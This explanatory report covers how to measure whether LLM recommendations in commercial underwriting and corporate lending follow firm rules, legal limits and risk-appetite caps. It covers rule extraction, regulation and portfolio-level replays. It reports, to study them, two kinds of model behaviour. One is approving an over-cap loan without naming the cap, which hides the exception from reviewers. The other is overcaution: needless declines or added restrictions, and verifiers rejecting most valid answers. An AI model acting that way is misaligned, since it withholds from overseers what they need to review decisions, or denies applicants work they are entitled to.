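# Measuring whether LLM recommendations follow guidelines and risk-appetite limits in regulated decisions

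## Rules, risk appetite and what counts as a compliant recommendation

Insurers and banks decide whether to take on a risk by comparing the facts of a case with written rules. A large language model (LLM), a program trained on text that can read documents and write about them, can do much of this work. Given the case file, it recommends that the firm accept the case, decline it or refer it to a human. A person or another system may then act on that recommendation. Measuring compliance means checking how often these recommendations follow the rules and limits that bind the firm. The result depends heavily on what the tester counts as a rule, a case and a breach.

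### From the file to the decision

A business that wants commercial insurance sends the insurer a bundle of documents. An underwriter, the employee who judges the risk, reads them against the guideline, which is the firm's written instructions for deciding cases, usually a manual. *Agentic AI for Commercial Insurance Underwriting with Adversarial Self-Critique* (Roy and Singh, 2026) describes an LLM system built for this job and tested on 500 cases. The system gathers the application, inspection reports, financial statements and account history, along with the relevant passages of the insurer's manual. A model (Claude Sonnet 4.5, released by Anthropic in 2025) picks out the risk factors, checks them against the manual and works out a preliminary premium. It then chooses "bind" (commit the insurer to the cover), "decline" or "refer", and attaches its supporting facts and any open questions.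 A human underwriter, who alone can commit the insurer, accepts, changes or overrides the result.

One of their cases was a 15-unit apartment building from 1970 with a good claims record. The inspection report noted that the wiring was original, and the manual had a section on electrical systems in buildings from before 1980. The model's first draft recommended binding at a reduced premium and left out any electrical work. A second model pass pointed to the manual, and the revised draft kept the reduced premium but required an electrical update within a year. The human underwriter had independently reached the same decision. Because both drafts recommended binding, a checker who looked only at that would have scored them the same.

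A referral is the right outcome when the rules require human review or a decisive fact is missing. In another case, a restaurant's application reported no liquor service, but the menu in the file listed a full bar. Nobody can apply a rule about liquor liability until someone asks the restaurant whether it serves alcohol.

Corporate lending follows the same process with different documents: the borrower's accounts, an appraisal of the property that secures the loan, and the terms of the request. An analyst drafts a recommendation, and an officer or committee with authority over loans of that size and type decides. The Comptroller of the Currency's *Real Estate Lending Standards* (2023), which apply to national banks in the United States, consist of a short federal rule from 1992 and longer guidelines that the banking agencies issued together. The rule requires each bank to keep a written real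 estate lending policy, which its board must review and approve at least once a year. The policy must contain underwriting standards that are "clear and measurable", including limits on the size of a loan relative to the value of the property. This requirement pushes banks towards numerical rules, which are easier to test a model against.

### Law, the firm's own rules and its appetite for risk

The constraints on a recommendation come from different sources, and the consequences of a breach depend on the source. Law binds the firm whatever its manual contains, and nobody at the firm can waive it. If a lending manual required staff to reject borrowers on grounds that anti-discrimination law forbids, a model that followed the manual perfectly would produce unlawful recommendations.

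The guideline is the firm's own set of rules, which it can rewrite. The firm can also allow policy exceptions, which are departures that someone must identify, justify and record. Under the Comptroller's guidelines, a bank can approve loans case by case to creditworthy borrowers who do not fit its general policy.

A firm's rules reflect its risk appetite, which is the kinds and total amount of risk it is willing to take. The Federal Reserve's *Interagency Guidance on Concentrations in Commercial Real Estate Lending* makes the board of directors or a board committee responsible for deciding the level and nature of commercial property lending acceptable to the bank, including any commitment to particular borrowers or property types. A statement of appetite such as "We lend cautiously on offices" is too general to check against a case file. It becomes testable once the firm turns it into a risk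 limit, a number that applies to one case or to the whole portfolio.

Several of these constraints can apply to a single ratio. Under the Comptroller's guidelines, a bank sets its own ceilings on loan-to-value, the loan as a percentage of the property's value, and should keep them at or below the supervisors' ceilings of 65% for raw land, 75% for land development, 80% for commercial construction and 85% for completed commercial buildings. If a bank sets its ceiling at 80% for both construction and completed buildings, an 82% loan on a finished office block breaks only the bank's rule, while an 82% loan to build the block also exceeds the supervisors' limit. Banks may exceed the supervisors' limit where other credit factors support the loan, provided they identify such loans in their records, report the total to the board every quarter and keep that total under a separate ceiling. So a tester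 has to know the source of each rule, whether the firm may depart from it, and by what procedure.

A rule applies when the facts of the case meet its conditions, so that a recommendation can obey it or break it. The 65% limit, for example, does not apply to an office block. Supervisors set no loan-to-value ceiling for a permanent mortgage on an owner-occupied home, though from 90% upwards they expect mortgage insurance or collateral that the bank could readily sell. A compliance slip is a recommendation that conflicts with an applicable rule or risk limit, whatever the cause and however small the harm. Roy and Singh use nearly the same definition, counting conflicts with "a stated rule or appetite constraint".

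### A loan at 82%

Suppose a bank's policy caps loans on completed commercial property at 80% of value. A company asks for $8.2 million against a building appraised at $10 million, which is 82% of value and $200,000 over the cap. An experienced credit officer approves the loan based on the borrower's cash flow and a long lease to a solid tenant. She records an exception that states the cap, the excess and her reasons, and gets the approval the policy requires for exceptions. A model given the same file also recommends approval, citing the cash flow and the lease but not mentioning the cap.

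Accuracy is the share of recommendations that match the reference answer, the outcome experts have set as correct. The model scores full marks on accuracy here because its recommendation and the reference answer are both "approve". It fails on compliance because the policy allowed this loan only as a recorded exception.

When a bank approves a loan over the cap, the Comptroller's guidelines call for a written justification that sets out all the relevant credit factors and stays permanently in the loan file. Bank examiners read the exception reports and treat an excessive number of exceptions as a possible sign that underwriting is weakening or that the policy needs revising. A model that approves loans over the cap without recording exceptions would keep the number of reported exceptions low while the bank's lending moved further from its policy.

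A recommendation can also follow every written rule and still be wrong in the expert's judgment. Another company asks for a loan at 75%, and its file satisfies every rule. The model recommends approval, but the officer declines because the building's only tenant is about to leave, a risk the policy doesn't cover.

| File | Expert's decision | Model's recommendation | Matches the expert's outcome? | Breaks a rule? |
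|---|---|---|---|---|
| 82%, strong borrower | Approve with a recorded exception | Approve, cap not mentioned | Yes | Yes |
| 82%, strong borrower | Approve with a recorded exception | Approve, exception named and justified for sign-off | Yes | No |
| 82%, strong borrower | Approve with a recorded exception | Decline | No | No |
| 75%, only tenant leaving | Decline | Approve | No | No |

The row with the needless refusal points to a weakness in compliance as a goal. A model that declined every application would never exceed a lending cap, and unless the firm had rules against wrongful refusal, it would look perfectly compliant while being useless. In Roy and Singh's test, the full system declined or added restrictions unnecessarily in about 3% of cases. Evaluations should therefore report accuracy alongside compliance.

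Roy and Singh report accuracy and compliance separately. Their model working alone matched the experts' decisions in 92% of the 500 cases and complied with the guidelines in 95%. Adding the second pass raised these figures to 96% and 98.5%. The model alone therefore made about 40 wrong decisions and about 25 guideline violations, but finding out how far these overlap would require comparing the two measures case by case. If all 25 violations were among the 40 wrong decisions, checking accuracy would have caught them. If many were among the 460 decisions that matched the experts', like the loan at 82%, a firm that tracked only accuracy would have missed them.

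### The simplest measure and the choices inside it

The most direct way to put a number on compliance is a proportion:

compliance rate = recommendations that conflict with no applicable rule ÷ all recommendations tested

A compliance rate of 95% depends as much on choices the tester made beforehand as on the model.

The tester has to choose which rules to count. Legal duties, documentation rules and portfolio limits can each be included or left out. The model's approval at 82% fails if the list includes the duty to record exceptions, but passes if the list contains only the cap and the tester reasons that the bank may exceed it anyway. Roy and Singh used one insurer's guidelines and left the excerpts out of their published prompts because they are proprietary, so an outsider cannot tell which rules were used to calculate the 98.5%.

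The choice of cases can change the compliance rate even more. If 10 of 100 loan applications exceed the cap, a model that ignores the cap and recommends plain approval for all 100 has a compliance rate of 90%, assuming no other rule applies. Its rate on the 10 applications that exceed the cap is zero. Roy and Singh drew 100 simple, 250 medium and 150 complex cases from a curated collection, and a different mix could well have given a different rate. They regard their results as an upper bound on what the system would achieve in daily use. Their published figure of 1.5% would equal 7.5 of the 500 cases, so it is either rounded or based on a count of something other than whole cases.

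Testers then have to decide whether a recommendation broke a rule. Simple code can check a numerical limit, such as whether 82 exceeds 80. Deciding whether the reasons for an exception are good enough takes judgement, and two careful reviewers may disagree. In Roy and Singh's study, domain experts reviewed each output and classified the errors. Other testers give this task to a second model, which makes errors of its own.

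### Which of these decisions the law treats as high-risk

The European Union's AI Act puts heavier duties on AI systems that it classes as high-risk. These include systems that evaluate individuals' creditworthiness or establish their credit scores, except those used to detect financial fraud, and systems that assess risk and set prices for individuals in life and health insurance.

The words "natural persons" exclude much of the business described above. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, issued for consultation in May 2026, a system that assesses only companies is not high-risk, even if the owner's personal credit backs the company's loan, because the company is the main beneficiary. Motor and home insurance are also outside the category. Sole traders count as natural persons, but one of the Commission's examples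 of a system that is not high-risk scores the owner of an unincorporated business from business data alone. The high-risk duties would therefore not apply to most corporate lending and commercial underwriting, but they would normally apply to a model that makes recommendations on consumer loans, mortgages or life cover.

Having a human make the final decision does not change whether a system is high-risk. The Commission's draft bases that classification on the system's intended purpose and treats human oversight as a duty that applies to high-risk systems. A provider can claim an exemption for narrow procedural or preparatory tasks, but not if the system profiles people.

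These duties are not yet in force. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the AI Omnibus, took effect on 27 July and postponed them, according to *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* by the law firm White & Case. They will now apply to credit scoring and to life and health insurance from 2 December 2027. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline of the law that its research service updated in October 2026, lists late technical standards among the reasons for the delay. *From Principles To Practice* (2026), a survey by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, confirmed the new date in November and lists the requirements that will then apply, including risk management, logging, human oversight and accuracy. None of the listed requirements sets a rate at which recommendations must follow a firm's own guidelines. The survey also describes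 the United Kingdom as relying on its existing financial rules, with no AI-specific statute.

In the United States, insurance is regulated mainly by the states. Their regulators work together through the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), which adopted a Model Bulletin on insurers' use of AI in 2023. The bulletin sets out what regulators expect on governance, documentation, testing and outside vendors, based on existing insurance law. About 24 states had adopted it by March 2026, according to an article on the legal news site Mondaq, which also quotes the NAIC's position that existing insurance laws apply "regardless of whether decisions are made by humans, algorithms ..." An autumn article on Mondaq still put the number at roughly half the states and said that only Colorado had imposed new requirements by legislation, with the implementing rules still outstanding. The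 NAIC has also drafted questions for examiners. According to Legal 500's *NAIC Releases Version 7.0 Of Its AI Risk Evaluation Supplement* (2026), the questions in Version 7.0 cover whether the human reviewer has real authority to reverse a decision and whether such reversals ever happen.

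## Turning written guidelines into rules that can be checked

A firm has to draw up its own list of rules for testing recommendations, because neither the AI Act nor the NAIC's bulletin provides one. Its source documents are mostly prose. *LLM-Based Policy Compliance Verification of Loan Applications* (Voboril, 2026) describes a prototype built at Erste Bank in Austria that uses Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 to extract rules from the bank's corporate lending policy and then check loan applications against them. Account managers prepare these applications to support lending decisions, so the prototype checked people's work rather than a model's recommendations. Scoring a model's recommendations would require the same kind of list.

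### From paragraphs to a rule list

The Erste policy is 50 pages long, with 90 numbered paragraphs and seven annexes. It belongs to the parent group, and the Austrian bank applies it with changes to three paragraphs, which Voboril substituted by hand before splitting the text. The numbered paragraph was the natural unit here, and some evidence suggests that paragraphs work well in general. *Executable Governance for AI* (Datla, Vurity and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar pipeline for AI regulations and standards and compares several ways of splitting them. Whole paragraphs worked best. Single sentences gave rules that had lost their qualifiers, and overlapping windows of text gave many duplicates.

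Most paragraphs of a lending policy don't specify what a loan application must contain, so the Erste prototype filters them. The model first removes paragraphs that contain no concrete requirement about the application's content, such as definitions, review procedures and rules on who may approve what. It then searches sample applications for the information each remaining paragraph requires and discards the paragraph if it doesn't find that information in any of them.

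A test of recommendations would need a different filter, because a paragraph on who may approve loans above a certain size is irrelevant to the content of the file but determines whether "refer to the credit committee" is the right recommendation. The comparison with samples is also risky, because if account managers habitually left out a required analysis, no sample would contain it and the filter could discard the requirement.

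The paragraphs that remain often depend on text elsewhere. For example, Erste requires covenants (promises by the borrower, such as keeping a financial ratio above a set level) once a loan passes a threshold, and an annex lists different thresholds for different countries. The model could look up those thresholds, read any other paragraph and consult an annex of 16 predefined policy exceptions. It could not open the 38 other documents the policy refers to, because Voboril had left them out of scope.

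In *From Regulation to Requirements*, Nair and Anish (2026) measured how often GPT-5 found such references in the European Union's data protection regulation (GDPR) and its AI Act. Nearly every reference it reported was real, but it missed 36 of 232 in the GDPR and 44 of 350 in the AI Act. One that it missed was a mention of "paragraphs 1 and 2" with no article number. Once a reference is found, someone still has to look up what it refers to. One requirement the model derived was "The system shall respect the conditions referred to in paragraphs 2 and 4". Human raters gave it the lowest score for correctness, and no one could check a case against it because it doesn't state the conditions.

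Sometimes a guideline has no cross-reference to the rule that decides a case. In a health insurance plan, the rule that decides whether an insulin pump is covered may be a short paragraph on durable medical equipment, far from the pages on diabetes. An ordinary search would favour the diabetes pages because they are on the same topic. To find the deciding rules, Pokharel, Hassanzadeh and Agrawal (2026), in *From Policy to Logic for Efficient and Interpretable Coverage Assessment*, had about 20 medical coding experts mark the passages that decide coverage and trained a search model on their choices.

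What comes out of all this is a record with fixed fields. An example from *Agentic AI and Retrieval-Augmented Models in Straight-Through Underwriting* shows why the fields matter. That 2026 study used a 143-page underwriting guidebook, written by a language model for the purpose, with 16 general requirements and six more for each of 127 types of business. One clause excludes restaurants that serve alcohol if more than half their revenue comes from it, "unless a liquor-liability rider is attached". (A rider is an addition to the policy.) As a record, the clause becomes:

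- **Condition:** the applicant is a restaurant that serves alcohol.
- **Requirement:** do not offer cover if alcohol brings in more than 50% of revenue.
- **Exception:** the cover includes a liquor-liability rider.
- **Source:** the guidebook and the number of the clause.

The Erste records have a separate field for policy exceptions, and a checker should also distinguish exceptions from cases that meet the rule's conditions. A restaurant with the rider complies with the rule as written, but insuring the same restaurant without it would require a policy exception. A checker that confused the two would either require paperwork for ordinary cases or let real departures from the rule through.

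The source field lets a reviewer go back to the original wording. Recording whether the text contains "shall", "should" or "may" also helps, and *ComplianceNLP* (2026) does this in a worked example from European investment law. Datla and colleagues found that their pipeline sometimes lost the distinction between these words, which can turn advice into an obligation or the reverse.

### What each kind of rule needs from the file

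Rules that look alike on the page can require very different checks. The examples below are simplified.

| Kind of rule | Example | What the check needs |
|---|---|---|
| Stated threshold | A loan may not exceed 80% of the property's value | One figure and a comparison |
| Exclusion | No cover for makers of fireworks | A reliable description of the business |
| Conditional duty | Loans above the country's threshold need covenants | Proof that the condition holds, then proof of the covenants |
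| Required document | Every file contains an industry risk analysis | The document, and some test of whether it is complete |
| Derived quantity | Total insured value at one site stays below a limit | Several figures and a formula |
| Judgement term | The borrower has "adequate" cash flow | Agreed criteria, or a reviewer |

Many real rules combine several of these. At Erste, a small or medium-sized company above a certain turnover needs a full questionnaire on environmental, social and governance risks, while one below it needs only a shorter document called a heatmap. For one application, the prototype extracted the turnover, correctly determined that the questionnaire was unnecessary, and then found that the heatmap was missing. A search for the word "questionnaire" would have got this wrong, as would a checker that stopped after determining that no questionnaire was needed.

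A correctly written rule can still give the wrong result if the values it checks are extracted or calculated incorrectly. *Governing the Edge* (2026) describes an underwriting prototype with ten rules for commercial property and vehicles. The prototype defines total insured value as the combined replacement cost of buildings, contents and business income at one location. If a model overlooks the contents, the total will be too low, and a site over the limit can appear to be under it. The strictest rules send a case straight to a human regardless of the system's confidence, but they rely on fields extracted from the application, with no outside record to confirm them. If the extraction misses a driver's violations, a rule about violations will not stop the case.

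Terms that require judgement are harder to check, because even a file containing every relevant fact may not settle whether they apply. One approach is to make the question that needs judgement as small as possible. *SCOPE* (2026) turns a policy into a program in which inexpensive language models answer narrow questions, fixed routines extract exact values, and Python code combines the answers into a verdict. A model may still have to decide whether a tenant is "reliable", but without having to do the arithmetic as well.

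A firm could also replace "adequate cash flow" with a measurable threshold, such as "annual cash flow of at least 1.25 times the loan payments". This changes the policy, because the threshold will exclude some borrowers whose cash flow an experienced officer would have called adequate. The people who own the policy should therefore make the change, not the person writing the test.

How much of a document can be tested depends on how it is written. Datla and colleagues had a model mark whether each extracted rule had an objective pass-or-fail test. It marked 86% of the rules from the American health privacy regulation as testable, but only 33% of those from the AI Act's articles on high-risk systems. A compliance rate based only on testable rules doesn't measure compliance with the rest, so a tester should publish the number of rules left out alongside the rate.

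### Whether the list is complete

Voboril ran the Erste extraction five times to check whether it produced the same rules. Each run extracted 34 to 36 rules from the 90 paragraphs. Of the 37 distinct rules found, 33 (89%) appeared in all five runs, including all 16 that an expert had marked as critical. Every rule that refers directly to a policy exception also appeared in all five runs and was linked to the correct exception each time. The runs made 28 other links between rules and exceptions, many of which were valid, including some that ran through an intermediate paragraph. The final list contains the 36 rules that appeared in at least three runs.

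This is good evidence that the extraction is consistent, but weaker evidence that it is complete, because the same model with the same instructions can skip the same paragraph five times. Voboril reports no systematic review of the discarded paragraphs and does not say whether the expert chose the 16 critical rules from the policy or from the extracted list. The 16 rules show that the extraction missed nothing critical only if the expert chose them from the policy; otherwise, they show only that the runs agreed with one another.

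The difference matters because a test can't detect violations of a rule that was left off the list. Suppose a model makes 100 recommendations, of which eight ignore the covenant requirement and two others exceed a lending cap. The true compliance rate is 90%. If the extraction dropped the covenant paragraph, the tester would report 98%. The eight cases would pass every remaining check, so no one would review them.

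*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) names two properties that a translated policy needs, coverage and faithfulness. Coverage means that every relevant requirement appears in the rules, and faithfulness means that the source text justifies every rule. Failures of faithfulness are often easier to spot. A rule that has lost its exception will flag good recommendations, and the people handling those flags will complain. But a rule that has become too lenient is as hard to spot as a missing one, because in both cases bad recommendations pass without a flag.

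Measured coverage varies. Datla and colleagues compared extracted rules with passages that human annotators had marked as containing obligations. At least one extracted rule matched 76% of the marked passages in the health privacy regulation and 75% in a Microsoft standard, but only 55% in the AI Act articles, a rough figure based on just 20 passages. In *Who Gets Heeded?* (2026), an audit of American environmental rulemaking, a pattern-based search found 569 obligations in one proposed rule, and a further pass found another 278, an increase of 49%. Most of the additions either had no obvious "must" or "shall" with a named subject or appeared inside definitions.

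Models do not always err in this direction. When Nair and Anish asked GPT-5 which clauses of the GDPR implied a requirement for software, it wrongly included 61, and their accuracy figure implies that it missed only about six. Someone reading the output can delete the 61 but won't see the six, which Nair and Anish describe as "silently excluded".

An expert who reviews only the finished list will have trouble noticing a missing rule, so someone also needs to read the discarded paragraphs. This is practical for a policy the size of Erste's. Datla and colleagues estimate that an experienced annotator needs five to eight minutes per rule, so 36 rules would take three to five hours, plus the time to read the rest of the document. Because the prototype extracts its rules once and stores them, the bank would have to repeat this work only when the policy changed.

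### Five verdicts on eleven loan files

Voboril then applied the 36 rules to 11 real loan applications that had not served as samples during extraction. All 11 contained policy exceptions that the bank already knew about. For each of the resulting 396 checks, the model gave a verdict with a justification based on the file.

| Verdict | When the prototype gives it | Checks |
|---|---|---|
| Compliant | The file satisfies the rule, or the rule does not apply | 290 |
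| Policy exception | The file meets the conditions of a predefined exception | 41 |
| Non-compliant | The rule applies and the file does not satisfy it | 38 |
| Missing information | The check needs something that is unavailable | 25 |
| Manual review required | The rule calls for human judgement | 2 |

The prototype marked 11 of the 13 exceptions the bank knew of in these files. With so few cases, a 95% confidence interval for this detection rate is wide, running from about 58% to 96%. The prototype also found genuine exceptions that nobody had marked, such as missing collateral, so the bank's list was incomplete and the share of all exceptions the prototype caught is unknown.

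The model's two misses had different causes. In one file, it correctly identified that an exception applied but gave the verdict "compliant" because the application already disclosed it. That reading is defensible, since an account manager who names an exception has done at least part of what the policy demands, and the list of verdicts has no entry for "exception, properly recorded". In the other file, the new loan lacked covenants, but covenants from an earlier loan appeared at the end of the document. The model could not determine which loan they belonged to and did not flag the problem. The right verdict would have been "missing information" or "manual review required".

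The prototype also incorrectly marked some rules as non-compliant or as policy exceptions. Voboril found these errors when reviewing examples with an expert, and concluded that the prototype tends to flag too much. For a tool that supports human reviewers, this may well be better than flagging too little, although 106 verdicts other than "compliant" across 11 files leave reviewers nearly ten per file to read. When the tool is used to measure compliance, the false flags make compliance look worse than it is.

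How often this happens is unknown. A false-positive rate is the number of wrong flags divided by the number of checks in which nothing was wrong, so calculating it would require a correct answer for all 396 checks. Voboril judged that this would take too much expert time and had only selected findings reviewed. Comparing the 41 "policy exception" verdicts with the 13 known exceptions doesn't show how many verdicts were mistaken either, because related rules cover different aspects of the same topic and one missing document can produce several flags.

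Even with these uncertainties, the five verdicts are much more useful than pass or fail, because they call for different responses. A non-compliant file needs correcting, a policy exception needs a justification and a signature, and missing information needs to be found. Most of the 25 "missing information" verdicts arose because a rule referred to a document that the prototype could not open, so they reflect the set-up of the test more than the loans. The expert confirmed one finding, a missing industry risk analysis, as correct, but it also reflects the set-up more than the loan, because the model had not received the full set of documents.

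If a tester could record only pass or fail, they would have to count the 68 verdicts that are neither compliant nor non-compliant as one or the other. For the same files and model findings, the pass rate would be 73% if all 68 counted as failures and 90% if they all counted as passes.

The scheme would benefit from a sixth verdict for rules that did not apply, for instance because the borrower was below the relevant size. The published counts include these under "compliant", together with rules that the file satisfied. If 100 of the 290 "compliant" verdicts were for rules that did not apply, excluding them would raise the non-compliant share from 38 in 396 (9.6%) to 38 in 296 (12.8%).

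### Policies as executable rules

Once a rule has an exact condition and an exact requirement, ordinary software can apply it. The language model is then needed only to translate the policy into rules and extract facts from each case. Pokharel and colleagues did this for health insurance, using rules made of yes-or-no properties of a medical procedure and leaving coverage decisions to human reviewers. They report a 44% reduction in the cost of running the model and a 4.5% improvement in F1 score, which combines the share of findings that are correct with the share of correct answers found.

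Amazon Web Services sells a more ambitious version. *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification* describes how it translates a policy into logical formulas that experts can inspect and correct. When a chatbot answers a question about the policy, three language models separately translate the answer into the same notation. A solver, a program that works out whether a set of logical statements can all be true together, then tests whether the answer follows from the rules. It can return seven findings. One, "satisfiable", means that the answer might be right or wrong depending on facts that nobody has supplied, which is close to Erste's "missing information".

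The team tested the system on 563 question-and-answer pairs, three times each, using policy translations that no human had corrected. The system wrongly approved an answer in 10 of the 1,689 decisions, which the team reports as 99.4% soundness. However, it approved only 169 of the 1,131 valid answers, a recall of 14.9%. The team acknowledges that soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a system that approved nothing would score 100%. The wrong answers in the test were artificial, made by removing or altering conditions in correct ones.

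This much caution may be acceptable in a chatbot that can revise its answer or pass the customer to a person, but it would be a serious problem when measuring compliance. If the system scored a set of fully compliant recommendations with the same recall, it would mark only about one in seven as "valid". A tester who took that share as the compliance rate would greatly underestimate it.

Experts spent several hours correcting the translated version of Ryanair's refund policy by hand, which raised recall from 25% to 45.5% and cut wrong approvals from two to none in a test of 62 items. They had already seen about two-thirds of those items, so part of the gain may come from fixing those specific cases.

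Code is attractive because it gives the same answer every time. *Confidently Wrong* (Simpson, Kozak and Doake, 2026) studied rules with nested exceptions, of the form "A is required unless B applies, unless C overrides B". In its construction insurance test, GPT-5.4's accuracy rose from 96.6% to 100% between March and April 2026, although neither the prompt nor the model's name had changed. The next change could lower accuracy. Simpson and his co-authors work for a company that sells a rule engine, which matched the expected answers in all 225 main scenarios. The paper acknowledges that this was because the engine was executing the formal rules that defined those answers. On a further 20 difficult insurance cases, both the engine and GPT-5.4 made no mistakes, while three other model set-ups each failed the same case.

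Applying rules consistently doesn't correct errors made in translating a policy into those rules. Ryanair's policy states early on that passengers who didn't travel on a flight that operated get no refund. Exceptions, including one for passengers denied boarding, come later. An and colleagues found that the automatic translation had encoded the broad statement without its exceptions, so the rules contradicted each other for anyone denied boarding. The solver detected the conflict because the translation included both rules. If the translation had omitted the later passage, the software would have refused those passengers a refund every time, and no contradiction would have revealed the error.

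## Constraints that a single case cannot reveal

A checker that uses a rule list like Erste's compares one loan file at a time with each rule, which is enough for a loan-to-value cap. But some constraints apply to a whole set of recommendations, and a firm can break them without any single file looking wrong. Examples are limits on the total amount of one type of risk and the duty to treat applicants equally whatever their race or age. An unfair refusal can look reasonable until someone compares it with the answer another applicant received.

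### From the board's appetite to a number

The usual definitions of risk capacity, risk appetite and risk limits come from the Financial Stability Board's *Principles for An Effective Risk Appetite Framework* (2013), which sets out what supervisors worldwide should expect of large financial institutions. Risk capacity is the most risk a firm can take on with its current resources before breaching constraints such as capital requirements and obligations to depositors or policyholders. Risk appetite is the kinds and total amount of risk the firm is willing to take, which must stay within that capacity. Risk limits divide the appetite among business lines, legal entities, types of risk and concentrations, such as lending to one industry or region.

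Suppose a bank has lent $200 million in total. Its board might turn general statements into limits like these:

| Board's statement | Risk limit | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Construction is a small part of our lending | At most 15% of the book in construction | $30 million |
| We do not depend on one region | At most 40% of the book in any region | $80 million |
| Most of our borrowers are financially sound | At most 10% of the book in the two weakest borrower grades | $20 million |

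A borrower grade is the bank's own rating of how likely a borrower is to repay. A loan to a weak builder counts towards all three limits, so the bank needs room under each.

"A small part of our lending" could mean 12% or 15%. The firm has to choose the number, because a tester who guesses it may measure compliance with the wrong limit. *OpenPM* (2026), a system for testing LLM portfolio managers, illustrates this risk. Its "conservative" setting allows at most 5% of a portfolio in any one holding, "balanced" allows 10% and "aggressive" 25%. A language model converts descriptions such as "a cautious retiree" into limits of the same kind. If the result is uncertain or contradictory, the system flags it and applies the balanced limits. For a client who really was cautious, that would double the permitted size of a holding, and a portfolio that broke the client's true limit could pass.

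Insurers face the same two levels of constraint. In *Multi-Agent AI Architecture for Regulated Insurers* (2026), an automated underwriter chooses which policies to accept so as to maximise expected profit, subject to two conditions:

expected loss on each accepted policy ≤ τ

sum of value at risk over all accepted policies ≤ k

Value at risk is a loss that a policy will exceed only with a small, stated probability. The threshold τ applies to one policy, so a checker can test it with one file, but testing the capital limit k requires a list of every policy the insurer has accepted. Even then, summing value at risk across the policies is a crude measure, because the total is the same whether a hundred insured houses stand on one flood plain, where one flood could damage them all, or in a hundred different towns. The Financial Stability Board tells firms to consider such correlated losses when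 they set limits.

### The third construction loan

The bank with the $200 million book has already lent $28.5 million for construction, which leaves $1.5 million under its cap. Developers now apply for loans of $0.6 million each, and every application meets all the rules for a single loan.

| Loans approved | Construction total | Room under the cap |
|---|---|---|
| None | $28.5 million | $1.5 million |
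| One | $29.1 million | $0.9 million |
| Two | $29.7 million | $0.3 million |
| Three | $30.3 million | Over by $0.3 million |

The third loan breaks the limit even if its file is identical to the first.

This assumes that the book stays at $200 million, for instance because other borrowers repay as much as the developers borrow. If the three loans enlarged the book to $201.8 million, the cap would rise to $30.27 million, and the third loan would still push construction lending slightly over it. Another $1 million of lending outside construction would raise the cap to $30.42 million and make the same loan compliant. A tester therefore has to fix the size of the book, or state how it changes, before calling any loan a breach.

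The model can't apply the cap reliably unless the prompt includes the current construction total, counting loans the bank has approved but not yet paid out. The prompt also needs to include the cap, the definition of a construction loan and an instruction for handling a loan that would exceed the cap, which might be to decline it, refer the case or offer the remaining $0.3 million. If the prompt omits the total, a breach is a fault in the system around the model.

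Even a correct total can go out of date within minutes. Suppose the bank's software sends the model three applications at once, each with the total given as $28.5 million. Each loan appears to bring the total to $29.1 million, so the model recommends all three, and together they break the cap. To prevent this, the software can reserve the amount as soon as the model recommends a loan and release it if the officer refuses or the borrower withdraws.

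A tester can check these constraints by replaying cases in order. The tester sets the book to its starting state, compares each recommendation with the room left under the limit, and updates the total before presenting the next application. Updating the total from the reference answers puts every model in the same position at each step, so an early mistake doesn't affect later cases. Updating it from the model's own recommendations shows where the book would end up if the bank accepted them all.

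If a model ignores the cap and recommends approving all of ten applications, a case-by-case check gives it a compliance rate of 100%. Replaying the applications shows that eight of the ten recommendations break the cap, a compliance rate of 20%, whether the running total uses the reference answers or the model's own recommendations. But with the reference answers, the total never passes $29.7 million, so each bad recommendation appears to exceed the cap by only $0.3 million. With the model's own recommendations, construction lending reaches $34.5 million, $4.5 million over the cap.

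### What existing tests measure

Ordinary software can easily add up loans, so a bank can enforce the cap with a hard gate, a rule that program code applies and the model cannot reinterpret. The gate would stop the third loan whatever the model recommended. But a test run with the gate on mainly measures the gate, so a tester who wants to know how the model behaves has to turn the gate off and count the breaches.

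*Internalizing Investment Mandates* (2026) counts the days on which trading programs that are not language models broke portfolio rules. With nothing to correct its choices, a program trained to follow six rules broke them on 4.8% of test days. Programs given the same information but trained without the constraints broke them on 96% to 98% of days, so information about the state of the portfolio was not enough to ensure compliance. Counting days also suits portfolio limits because a single bad approval can keep a loan book over its cap for months.

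Comparable figures for language models are scarce. *Agentic Trading* (2026), a survey of LLM trading systems, found that designers often specify risk controls but that evaluations rarely isolate the effect of those controls.

One benchmark for insurers reports a compliance score, but the score measures something else. *Prudential Reliability of Large Language Models in Reinsurance* (Dong, 2025) presents the Reinsurance AI Reliability and Assurance Benchmark (RAIRAB). Reinsurance is insurance that insurers buy for themselves. Dong, who works at Reinsurance Analytics, tested six families of models on tasks such as interpreting contract clauses, validating claims and working out how exposures accumulate. The tests used about 200 synthetic or reconstructed documents, and the full set is not public.

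RAIRAB scores "Compliance Alignment" from 0 to 1 using a checklist of governance records. Evaluators look for evidence that the firm separates development from validation, tracks versions and documents human approval. Models with only a task instruction scored 0.39, and adding a few worked examples raised this to 0.57. A set-up that also retrieved source documents, kept logs and included human review scored 0.82. Much of that last increase follows from how the score is defined, since logs and recorded approvals are the kind of evidence that raises it.

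A conventional rule-based system got the lowest score, 0.34, because it produced no such records, yet a program with fixed rules could apply the construction cap perfectly. A model that recommended all ten construction loans could still score well if its version and approval records were in order. The score may help an auditor judge whether a firm can reconstruct its decisions, but it doesn't measure how often recommendations follow rules or limits.

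### Moving one fact across a limit

Replays show whether a model breaks a limit, but a boundary test is a better way to find out whether the model applies the limit in the right place. The tester takes one file, changes a single input in small steps from one side of the limit to the other, and records each recommendation. Suppose a bank's policy sends loans above 80% of the property's value to a credit officer. Four models might respond like this:

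| Behaviour | 78% | 79% | 80% | 81% | 82% | 83% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the rule | Accept | Accept | Accept | Refer | Refer | Refer |
| Applies the limit too late | Accept | Accept | Accept | Accept | Accept | Refer |
| Has no stable limit | Accept | Refer | Accept | Refer | Accept | Refer |
| Moves the wrong way | Refer | Refer | Refer | Accept | Accept | Accept |

The tester notes where the recommendation changes, whether it changes only once and whether it becomes stricter as the risk rises. Smaller steps near the limit, such as 79.9% and 80.1%, locate the change more precisely. The correct answer at exactly 80% depends on the rule's wording, because "may not exceed 80%" permits it and "must be below 80%" does not. Each step also needs several repetitions, since a model's answer to the same prompt can vary from run to run.

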